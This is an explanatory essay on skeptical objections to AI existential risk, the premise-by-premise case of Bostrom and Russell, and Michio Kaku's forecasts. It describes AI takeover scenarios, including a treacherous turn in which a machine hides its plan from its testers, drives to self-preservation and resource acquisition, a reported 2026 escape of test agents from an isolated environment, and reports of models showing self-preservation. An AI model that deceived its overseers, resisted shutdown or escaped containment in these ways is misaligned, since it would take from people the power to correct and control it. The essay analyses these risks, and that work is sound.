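# Skeptical responses to AI existential risk: the main objections, Michio Kaku's view, and the case made by Bostrom and Russell

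## What is in dispute, and who the skeptics are

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity or permanently end human control of the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell each wrote a book that gave this worry its best-known form, and by 2026 senior people at the companies that build the most capable systems were voicing it in public. A skeptic may reject the claim outright, think the danger is real but very improbable, or have no firm opinion on the odds but think the subject gets far more attention than it deserves. A good reply to one of these positions may not address the others.

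### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because the survivors could rebuild. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count as existential, even with billions of people still alive under it.

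Extinction, the simplest case, means that no one survives, for instance because of a virus. Disempowerment means that people survive but permanently lose control over their future. Machines might run the economy, the courts and the armies while people live in comfort, with about as much say in events as the animals in a nature reserve. Takeover is an event in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, for instance by seizing the networks that run power grids and weapons. A takeover could end in extinction or disempowerment, but disempowerment could also happen without a takeover if people willingly handed over one decision after another until they could no longer take any back.

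Superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds people in practically all the abilities that matter for getting things done. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, since it cannot run a company or persuade people. Superintelligence is a higher level of ability than artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means a machine that does about as well as people across a wide range of tasks.

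People on both sides use these terms loosely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds that Aidan Gomez, a critic of the talk about extinction, uses "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. It finds similar looseness in Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field who takes the danger very seriously. The paper proposes reserving "existential risk" for extinction, since most of the public discussion is about that. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.) The narrower usage is tidy, but it makes the skeptic's job too easy. Someone who showed that machines could never kill everybody would have disproved existential risk as defined, even though permanent loss of control would be as possible as before.

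Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports two statements from September 2026 that show the difference between extinction and disempowerment. Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent. ("Alignment" is the work of making an AI system's goals match what its makers or users want.) Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at the rival company OpenAI, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. Because Christiano's conditional prediction is about disempowerment rather than extinction, an argument that a few million people would always survive somewhere would count against Hubinger's claim but hardly affect Christiano's.

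### Misuse and loss of control

"Doom", as Axios observes, is a catch-all. It covers two quite different routes to disaster.

In one of them, people use AI to do the damage, on purpose or by accident. The standard worry is that AI could help people build a weapon of mass destruction that used to require a state laboratory. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of an AI system for designing medicines, which Urbina and colleagues modified in 2022 to propose toxic molecules instead. The system worked as its operators asked, and produced thousands of candidate chemical warfare agents, some of them potentially deadlier than any known one.

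The other route is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human interests and people cannot stop it. A chess program has a goal in the sense that it picks moves that lead to a win, without any feelings or malice. People who worry about loss of control mostly need to assume goals only in this sense, but in a far more capable machine.

Misuse requires a person who wants to do harm and a system that is very good at something dangerous, such as chemistry, while loss of control usually presupposes AGI or superintelligence. So the objection that superhuman machines are a long way off, even if correct, does not address the risk of misuse.

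Most skeptics dispute the risk of losing control of AI, which is also the more prominent concern in the academic literature. Many of them accept that misuse is dangerous. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, regards cyberattacks and disinformation as serious risks but knows of no realistic scenario for killing all humans, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Others go further and make misuse their main objection. They argue that the danger comes from people, and that talk of rebellious machines excuses the people responsible.

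Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks that admitting AI could be misused undermines the skeptics' case. His paper *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) calls deliberately malevolent AI the strongest argument against them. He reasons that one can dispute whether a well-meant system would go wrong by mistake, but nothing seems able to stop someone from designing a harmful one on purpose. This argument works against a person who denies that AI poses any danger. It is much weaker against Marcus, who doubts how large the harm would be, because wanting to end humanity does not give someone the means to do it.

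### Four kinds of skeptic

Yampolskiy later returned to the subject with Vemir Ambartsoumean, an independent researcher, in a longer work with almost the same title, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023). It cites well over a hundred works and sorts the objections into ten groups. The objections range from technical claims (self-improvement will hit diminishing returns) and moral ones (cleverer beings deserve to inherit the Earth) to plain abuse, such as calling the worried researchers a cult.

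They are not neutral. They say they classify skeptical arguments by the type of mistaken thinking involved, two of their group headings contain the word "illusion", and they conclude by calling unchecked skepticism a threat to humanity's long-term flourishing. Their replies are often only a sentence or two long, and most of the remarks they quote date from between 2014 and 2021, before ChatGPT and its successors changed common assumptions about machines. Their work is useful for finding out what people have said, but it is a poor guide to who is right. The treatment is thin partly because of the source material. Swoboda and colleagues point out that skeptics have mostly made their case in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, and have rarely developed it step by step in scholarly papers.

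Ten groups are more than anyone needs for finding their way about. Four will do.

Some skeptics think that superhuman machines are impossible, or so far off that nothing useful can be said about them yet. Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, is in this group. In remarks that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy collect, he says that the future is too uncertain for such worries to be worth much, and that he prefers to work on immediate, clearly defined problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks people confuse real progress in one particular aspect of AI with the far larger task of building a machine with a mind and will of its own. Of the four positions, this one is the most likely to be affected by new developments in AI, although only the claim that superhuman machines are far off, not the claim that they are impossible, can become outdated gradually.

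Other skeptics are willing to assume that the machines will arrive, but expect them to be harmless or at least controllable. The best-known is the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2018, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," and sees no reason why a clever machine should want to dominate anybody. Yann LeCun, for years the head of AI research at Facebook, has similarly argued that evolution gave people their drive for self-preservation and that engineers have no reason to build it into robots. The physicist Michio Kaku instead trusted that robots could be controlled with a chip that would shut them down if they had murderous thoughts.

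A smaller group doubts that machines could kill everyone. These skeptics can concede that a machine is brilliant and even hostile. In 2015 Jeff Hawkins, an engineer and brain theorist, considered an intelligent program that copies itself through a computer network. He concluded that it could do great harm but "couldn't kill all humans", since people can always turn a network off, however painful that may be. Marcus also belongs to this group, as the title of his *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) shows. He adds that most of the insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields from which they expect it to come, such as biology. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* endorses this complaint.

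Finally, some people object to the subject itself because they think it draws attention away from worse problems. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of existing systems, calls the story of AI as an existential threat a diversion and points to who is telling it. Gebru is a fierce critic of the technology companies, but Nick Clegg, as an executive at Meta, also wanted the focus on present-day issues. The linguist Emily Bender, in a remark that appears in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that news coverage treats insiders as the experts, whether they are enthusiastic or terrified, and puts everyone else in a "sceptics box". These objections don't depend on any particular forecast about machines, because whether a danger is real is a separate question from how much attention or scrutiny it gets.

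Few skeptics make only one kind of objection. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made three in a 2024 interview. She called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", said she did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, and added that the subject distracts from what matters now. Pinker has also made more than one. Scott Alexander, an exasperated opponent, quotes him in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* as arguing that any intelligent system can know only what observation and experiment have taught it. That objection concerns how much a machine could achieve, not what goals it would have.

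The case for existential risk is a chain of steps, and Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, objects to it on that ground. He says a failure at any step would prevent the apocalypse. Two skeptics can therefore disagree completely about which step is weak and both reject the conclusion without inconsistency. For the same reason, refuting one of a skeptic's arguments rarely settles the dispute. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy accuse skeptics of a paradox, saying they declare one thing impossible and then treat the outcome they would like as guaranteed. That criticism is fair when the same person makes both claims, but often the claims come from different people who have never agreed with each other.

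### From Turing to September 2026

The worry is about as old as the computer. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing said that once machines could think, people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could build a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He found it curious that this was so seldom said outside science fiction.

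The idea stayed on the margins of AI research for decades. In a passage that Yampolskiy reproduces, a 2009 panel of the field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reported overall skepticism about both an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control. Skepticism was still the respectable opinion in 2011, when Kaku published *Physics of the Future*, a popular forecast of the next hundred years of technology. In it he took a fairly calm view of thinking machines.

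Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) turned scattered warnings into a sustained argument. Russell, a computer scientist, restated the problem in *Human Compatible* (2019) as a fault in how researchers design machines. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed it. In July 2026, after OpenAI's test agents escaped an isolated environment and hacked another company, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government in an open letter for the means to pace AI development deliberately. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports more than 1,100 signatures, while The Next Web reports roughly 1,400.

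On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence that improves itself, and that the people building it earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger publicly agreed. In a qualification printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger*, he added that he thinks the risk from present models is low and that he fears a superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve AI systems. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause development. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop" and put his trust in markets, cooperation within the industry and engagement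 with government.

Coxon's post passed 150 million views. A nearly identical resignation message from Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. The argument had hardly changed, so Lichtenberg looks to the audience for an explanation. Americans had turned against new data centers early in 2026, and by September polls put opposition to a local one at 71 percent or more, so a warning about the companies behind them found a receptive audience. He also suggests an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he is right.

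## The case made by Bostrom and Russell, premise by premise

Bostrom and Russell reach the same worry by different routes, and neither man numbered his steps. Put together, their arguments come to six premises.

1. People can build machines more capable than themselves, within a time that matters.
2. The step from roughly human ability to far beyond it could be quick.
3. High ability does not bring good goals, and good goals are hard to specify.
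4. Most goals give a machine reason to stay in operation and gain resources.
5. People could not reliably switch off or correct such a machine.
6. The machine would have the means to overpower humanity.

If all six premises hold, a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals could take control of the world and keep it. A series on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) reduces Bostrom's argument to three theses: the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, its intelligence would not determine its goals, and very different goals would lead it to seek the same means. This shorter version leaves out steps that skeptics attack separately, such as the claim that people can build a superintelligence at all.

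### Ability: premises 1 and 2

Premise 1 makes one claim about possibility and another about timing. On possibility, Russell (2022) asks in *If We Succeed* what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms can outperform the human brain. The brain is itself such an arrangement, and nothing suggests that evolution produced the best one.

He was much more careful about dates. In 2019 he thought success quite unlikely within the next few years, and in 2022 he still believed several conceptual breakthroughs were missing. He liked to quote John McCarthy, a founder of the field, who guessed in 1977 that it would take "five to 500 years".

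Russell objects to confident denial. In *Human Compatible*, he tells the story of Ernest Rutherford, the most distinguished nuclear physicist of his day, who told a meeting on September 11, 1933 that anyone hoping for power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the report in the next morning's *Times*, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can dismiss a technology the day before someone sees how it could work, but not how often this happens, since few people retell the cases in which the expert was right.

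"A time that matters" does not have to be soon. Russell imagines that a superior alien civilization emails the United Nations to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity replies with an out-of-office message. He thinks nobody would dismiss such a warning as too distant, and he sees no reason to treat superintelligence differently.

Premise 2 is Good's intelligence explosion. Bostrom's version starts from a "seed AI", a system just capable enough to improve its own design. The speed of improvement matters because it determines how long everyone else has to respond. If the step beyond human ability takes decades, rival systems will appear, governments will pass laws, and engineers will learn from accidents. But one project could own the only superintelligence before its competitors knew about it if the step takes weeks.

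Bostrom calls the resulting position a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can shape the future as it likes. A system that turns such a lead into lasting control becomes what he calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals that can set policy for the whole world. He says the first superintelligence could become a singleton, but he doesn't claim that this is inevitable.

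### Goals: premises 3 and 4

The first half of premise 3 is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is one it pursues only as a means. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, nearly every point on the graph represents a possible machine. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, since a very unintelligent system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a system that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

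Bostrom's sample goals are deliberately silly. A machine's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the digits of pi, or make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip machine became the best-known example in the debate. It has no malice toward people, but it ranks possible futures by the number of paperclips in them, and a future in which people keep their cities, farms and bodies has fewer than one in which all that matter has been made into paperclips.

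The thesis depends on a narrow meaning of "intelligence". Bostrom uses the word only for skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a twinge on a Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

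The argument so far concerns which machines are possible. The opening post of the series on Philosophical Disquisitions highlights Bostrom's assumption that a superintelligence *could be* programmed with stable, overriding final goals. Even if terrible goals are possible, engineers might rarely produce them. Premise 3 therefore needs its second half, and most of the argument for that half comes from Russell.

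Russell uses the name "King Midas problem" for cases where a machine achieves exactly the objective people gave it but destroys things they forgot to mention. In the myth, Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and the gods granted his wish, so his food and his daughter turned to gold too. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that the danger comes from releasing an optimizer smarter than the people who wrote its objectives, with results they cannot predict and may not be able to undo.

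Russell traces the risk to how his own field defines machine intelligence. Researchers consider a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Machines have no objectives of their own, so people supply objectives for them to pursue. Russell calls this the standard model. He sees the same approach in control theory, where engineers minimize a cost function, and in economics, where planners maximize welfare. The mathematician Norbert Wiener saw the drawback in 1960, after he watched a program learn to play checkers far better than its creator. He wrote that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

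Russell's everyday example is the social media algorithm that chooses what users see in order to maximize clicks. It can get clicks by showing people what they like, but it can get more by making their views more extreme, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. Russell blames this for the resurgence of fascism and possibly the end of NATO. Those are large effects to attribute to one mechanism, but his argument depends only on the claim that a simple system with a slightly wrong objective can get results by altering the people it serves.

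Premise 4 is the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom developed from work by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. It holds that some means are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. A machine built to make paperclips can't make any while it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if it places no value on its own existence. Bostrom considers its reason to protect its goals in a sense even more basic. Software can copy itself, so it need not preserve any particular copy. But if its makers replace its goal of making paperclips with one of writing poetry, the world will end up with fewer paperclips, which is a loss by the machine's present standards.

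A modest goal doesn't obviously limit the resources a machine would use. Suppose its goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32 and that all of them meet the specification, and then to check the checks. Each round would add less certainty than the one before. But if checking has no downside for the machine and no other action would serve its goal better, even a tiny gain is reason enough to continue.

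Critics often overlook the qualifications Bostrom attaches to his argument. An agent might change its own goals to win the trust of others. One with good advisers might have little use for more intelligence. An agent that faces equally powerful competitors, or lacks the technology to expand easily, may not benefit from acquiring more resources. His claim that an agent would seek unlimited resources is about a singleton. In that extreme form, premise 4 assumes a machine that has already surpassed every rival, which is what premise 2 is meant to establish.

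### Control: premises 5 and 6

Bostrom uses a story from his 2014 book to argue that testing may not reveal that a machine is dangerous. The passage circulates as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In the story, driverless trucks crash less and military drones hit fewer bystanders as their software improves over some decades, and people conclude from solid data that smarter machines are safer. Then a laboratory builds a general system and studies it in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the outside world. The system behaves well, and increasingly so as it gets smarter, so the laboratory releases it and disaster follows.

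Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which a machine cooperates while it is weak, because that serves its goals best, and stops without warning once it is strong enough. A machine that shares human goals and a patient one that doesn't could produce identical test results. A machine that doesn't care about its own survival might even malfunction in some reassuring way and let the engineers scrap it, if this led them to put more trust in a successor with the same goal.

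The story shows that a machine could do well on tests and still cause disaster. It doesn't show that disaster is probable, because a safe machine would pass the same tests. This possibility is enough for premise 5, which is only that people could not *reliably* correct such a machine. It isn't enough to predict that they would fail.

Bostrom and Russell both support premise 6 by comparing humans to gorillas. Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and that the fate of humanity would likewise depend on what a superintelligence did. Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet their survival depends on human decisions about forests, mining and hunting, and most of the people who endanger them mean them no harm.

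In 2022 Russell put the same idea as a short argument. Intelligence gives humans power over other species, and people are going to build systems more intelligent than themselves. They will then have to keep power forever over entities more powerful than they are. By power he means the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. Bostrom himself points out a gap in the comparison with gorillas, which is that people get to act first by designing the AI, whereas gorillas never had a chance to design humans.

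Premise 6 adds something that premise 5 lacks. A computer worm can be almost impossible to eradicate and still be nowhere near conquering anything.

### One machine through all six steps

Bostrom illustrates the treacherous turn with an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. He uses the example only for this purpose, but it also illustrates the argument's other premises.

A rich sponsor pays a laboratory to build a machine that surpasses its engineers (premise 1). The machine turns out to be good at designing better versions of itself, and within weeks it is far ahead of every human expert and every rival system (premise 2). The engineers meant "happy" in the everyday sense, with friends, health and interesting work, but the machine pursues the feeling of pleasure. It is clever enough to know that the engineers meant something else, but knowing this gives it no reason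 to care (premise 3).

At first it can please the sponsor only by giving good advice, being charming and making money. Then it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would please the sponsor more fully and dependably. To implant them and keep them running, it needs to stay in operation, keep its goal unchanged, and have plenty of electricity, computers and medical equipment (premise 4). It also works out that the engineers would shut it down if they knew its plan, so it hides the plan and stays helpful and charming, and the engineers see a system that gets better with each test (premise 5). Once it is too strong for the sponsor or anyone else to resist, it implants the electrodes (premise 6).

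Bostrom's example ends with one grinning sponsor. Premise 4 extends the danger to everyone else, because other people might pull out the electrodes, and their power stations could supply backup systems in case the first set fails. The example also shows what happens if a premise is false. Without premise 3, the sponsor is simply happy, and without premise 6, the police arrive and the sponsor is the only victim of a horrible crime.

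### Where Bostrom and Russell part ways

Without premise 2, other laboratories in the story of the sponsor would have machines of similar ability, some of them working for the sponsor's family or the police, and the sponsor's machine might not be able to overpower everyone. Bostrom's argument is strongest when one system leaps ahead, because that gives it a decisive strategic advantage and leaves no rivals able to hold it back.

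Russell's argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap in machine intelligence. He rejects the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which machines pass people at a particular moment. A search engine, for example, has an excellent memory but can't plan, while a chess program can plan but has no memory. He expects machines to be far ahead of people in many areas for years before they are good at everything. He worries about giving machines a fixed objective, which does damage however fast they improve and becomes more dangerous as they become more competent. Having many systems would not reassure him much if they all followed this standard model.

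His argument doesn't even require a hostile act. In the NDTV interview *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, he describes a gradual loss of control. An office worker teaches an AI to do his job, firms and governments do the same on a larger scale, and people who no longer do the thinking lose the ability to do it. This route to disempowerment hardly depends on premises 2, 4 or 6, so refuting Bostrom's account of a sudden takeover does not address it.

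Russell thinks the fault lies in the design, so he proposes building machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those are. The formal version is an assistance game, in which a person and a robot both act to maximize the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each thing the person might want and revises these probabilities as it observes what the person says and does.

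A made-up case shows why the uncertainty matters. A gardening robot thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the owner wants an old tree gone, in which case felling it would gain 10 points, and a 10 percent chance that she loves it, in which case felling it would lose 50. Felling the tree scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so a robot that treated this average as its fixed objective would fell it. A robot that asks first fells the tree only if she agrees, so it can expect 0.9 × 10 = 9 points, minus any points lost by bothering her. Asking is better as long as it loses fewer than 5 points. Russell and his colleagues have proved, under certain assumptions, that a robot like this second one has no incentive to stop people from switching it off.

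If the repair worked, it would remove the dangerous form of premise 3 and with it much of premises 4 and 5. Russell acknowledges several difficulties. People's actions are an unreliable guide to their wishes. A machine that took every human move at face value would conclude that the loser of a chess game wanted to lose. People also disagree with one another, and their preferences change over time, so the machine might find it easier to change their wishes than to satisfy them. And nothing would stop a villain from building a machine of the old kind. Russell compares this to the problem of malicious software, which nobody has solved either.

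### Possible or likely

The two men defend some premises as possible and others as likely, and readers of either camp easily lose track of which is which.

| Premise | What the argument supports | What a forecast of catastrophe would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Machines can surpass people | Possible in principle; the date is a matter of judgment | That it happens while the other premises still hold |
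| 2. The step could be quick | Possible | A quick step in Bostrom's version, nothing in Russell's |
| 3. Ability does not bring good goals | Possible that brilliance and a terrible goal go together; likely that a fixed objective is wrong somewhere | That the error is grave and the makers leave it in |
| 4. Most goals favor survival and resources | Likely for many goals; unlimited only for a machine without rivals | That real machines have goals of this kind |
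| 5. People could not reliably stop it | Possible that a dangerous machine passes every test | That people do in fact fail to stop it |
| 6. It would have the means | Possible for the first superintelligence | That it really has them |

A string of possibilities shows only that catastrophe is possible. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, states Bostrom's conclusion with about the right caution: existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion, which is itself "a serious possibility". One can accept both claims and still think the danger improbable.

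To get a probability, one has to estimate how likely each premise is if the ones before it are true, and multiply the estimates. Six premises at 90 percent each give 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. At 70 percent each, the result is below 12 percent. If any single premise has a probability of 5 percent, the result can't exceed 5 percent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has done this kind of calculation with his own estimates. The result is the probability of disaster happening in this one way only. Russell's version has one fewer premise, and his scenario of a slow loss of control depends on a different set of premises.

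Bostrom and Russell would both answer that the possibility of disaster is enough to justify precautions when the stakes are this high. Russell concluded in 2019 that it "seems prudent" to prepare. A skeptic can reject that conclusion by arguing that the danger is extremely improbable, but not merely by calling it unproven, because neither man claimed to have proved it.

### What they say now

In September 2025 Bostrom said that "it's all happening now" and that the world seemed to be on track for AGI (Al-Sibai, 2025, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*). So he has become more confident of premise 1. He also thinks events have gone better in one respect than he feared in his book. In an interview with the Swiss news site Watson, *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d'années*, he points out that systems have approached human ability year by year,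 which left far more time to prepare than a sudden discovery would have. But premise 2 is about the step beyond human ability, and gradual progress up to that level doesn't rule out a sudden jump past it. In the same interview he says that alignment is far from solved and that the risk is considerable.

The surprise came in 2026. Developing superintelligence, writes Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The condition is ordinary mortality. He assumes that people alive today have 40 more years on average, and that a friendly superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everybody at once, launching raises life expectancy as long as

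(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, as long as *x* is below about 97 percent.

The limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit under the same formula would be 33 percent. When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, the best policy is often to wait, usually for less than ten years. For many settings, he favors moving fast to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

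Bostrom hasn't withdrawn a premise in any of this, and his opinion of the danger has changed much less than his opinion of what is worth risking. He takes a high risk of catastrophe as given and calculates whether people now alive should accept it. The calculation leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later, whose loss was the main reason existential risk mattered so much in *Superintelligence*. According to Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, an interviewer raised this with Bostrom, who calls himself a "fretful optimist", and he replied that he had been very concerned with it but was now looking at a different question. In a note at the head of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that finding the best timing all things considered would require weighing other important factors, and admits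 that he might never write the companion analysis. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly in favor of rushing and finds that position abhorrent.

Russell has moved the other way. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he accused governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (reported in Lithuanian in Lrytas' *Ekspertas*, 2026). In his paper, Bostrom names Russell among the writers whose roulette comparison he rejects. Surgery is the better comparison in one way, since it has a benefit to weigh against the risk. But Russell also objects that a few companies are taking the gamble on behalf of everybody else, and the surgery comparison doesn't capture this because a surgeon needs the patient's consent.

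He no longer sounds relaxed about premise 1 either. In the NDTV interview about losing control, he said that AI systems were already better mathematicians than all the mathematics professors. In another NDTV interview, *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he argued that merely slowing down was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants developers to have to show that a system is safe before releasing it, as makers of aircraft and medicines must.

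Some of Russell's recent rhetoric is loose. In Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he compares the limit for European nuclear plants, a one-in-10-million chance of failure per year, with the 60 or 70 percent risk of extinction that some engineers at AI companies gave him in conversation. He concluded that the industry was off "by a factor of 10 to 50 million". But 70 percent is 7 million times one in 10 million, and the nuclear figure is a yearly rate while the extinction figure is not. On premise 6, he told NDTV that machines might turn off the sun for a few days or strip the oxygen from the air. He thinks people can no more foresee the real method than chimpanzees can imagine nuclear weapons, which may be true but leaves no specific method to check.

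Russell's account of where the bad goals come from has also changed. In 2022 he held that people would insert the dangerous objectives themselves, and that there was no need to suppose machines would develop their own. He also expected the field to move back from pure deep learning towards systems built on logic and probability, which would have suited his proposed solution, but that has not happened. By 2026 he was calling the training of language models on vast amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe", and he told NDTV that today's systems have been observed to have a very strong instinct for self-preservation, though nobody gave them that objective. If he is right, the systems may have reasoned their way to it, as premise 4 predicts, or they may have picked it up from the human writing they learned to imitate. The second would be a different fault from the one he diagnosed in *Human Compatible*.

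## Michio Kaku's view in Physics of the Future and after

In "Rise of the Machines", the AI chapter of *Physics of the Future* (2011), Michio Kaku wrote that thinking machines might well become dangerous, but only toward the end of the century, by which time people could have a switch ready to shut them off. The book was a bestseller and came out three years before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Kaku is a theoretical physicist at the City College of New York who helped to found string field theory, though most people know him from television, where he explains science and predicts the future.

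### The argument of 2010 and 2011

The chapter starts from machines dumber than cockroaches and looks ahead in three periods, which Noguera summarizes in *Reading Notes, 9/9*. Kaku expects plenty of helpful robots in the period up to 2030. He expects them to be everywhere and have emotions by the middle of the century. He thinks machines with general intelligence will arrive only at the end of the last period, shortly before 2100, and that they will also be conscious.

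Kaku had given his reasons to Big Think in an interview recorded on September 29, 2010, about six months before the book came out. When the interviewer asked whether he believed in the coming singularity, the supposed moment when machines overtake people, he said he didn't know. Leading researchers at a conference had recently guessed from 20 to 1,000 years, and some had said never. Those who were sure of an early date were relying on Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every 18 months.

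Continued doubling is an enormous assumption over a long period. If computing power doubled every 18 months from 2010 to 2100, it would grow by a factor of 2⁶⁰, or about a billion billion. Kaku expected physical limits to end the doubling much sooner. As transistors shrink, they produce enough heat to melt the chip, and electrons leak out because the uncertainty principle limits how precisely anything can hold them in place. He expected the silicon era to last another 10 to 15 years and thought Silicon Valley could become a rust belt. Possible replacements, such as optical, quantum and DNA computers, were far from ready.

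Kaku still found it "definitely conceivable" that machines would be as smart as people by the end of the century. He expected machines, which in 2010 had the intelligence of insects, to match mice, then dogs and cats, and probably monkeys by 2100. He thought machines would become dangerous at the monkey stage, because monkeys make their own plans and "don't have to listen to you".

These two forecasts are hard to reconcile. If machines reach monkey-level and human-level intelligence at about the same time, little time would pass between the first disobedient machine and one that can outthink the people controlling it.

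Kaku's best-known safeguard is a chip in the robot's brain that shuts it off if it has murderous thoughts. He told Big Think that Isaac Asimov had advocated something similar in his Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey human orders. Unlike Asimov's laws, which make a robot incapable of deciding to kill, Kaku's chip is meant to stop a robot that may already want to.

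The book also discusses "friendly AI", a proposal closer to Asimov's. Kaku thinks robots will most likely be free to cause havoc but designed to want to be benevolent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, had introduced the term for a research problem he considered very hard. Kaku was much more hopeful that engineers would solve it.

*Robots will need 'chipping' to stop murderous thoughts* (2018) reports a Reddit question session in which Kaku granted that robots might one day get around any fail-safe, and said that people should then merge with them. The timing is a problem because people can merge on their own terms only while the fail-safe still works. After it fails, they need the cooperation of the machines they were trying to control.

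### From the ladder to the safeguards

Kaku never numbered his steps, but the argument has four.

1. Machines become dangerous when they start to form their own plans.
2. That is many decades away.
3. They will get there gradually, through stages that everyone can see.
4. People will therefore have time to add safeguards before they need them.

Kaku himself supplied a counterexample to step 1. *Powerful predictions for the future from a leading physicist* (Creighton, 2018) quotes him as saying, in a February 2018 interview at the World Government Summit in Dubai, that "the only immediate danger is automatic killing machines". He described a drone with permission to kill any human form it recognizes, which short-circuits and keeps shooting whatever anyone tells it. This drone makes no plans of its own and barely reaches the insect rung of his ladder. It gets out of control while doing the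 job its makers gave it, which is much closer to Russell's worry about fixed objectives than to a rebellion by robots as smart as monkeys. The chip would be of little use here because it detects murderous thoughts, and a drone built to kill would have them even when working properly.

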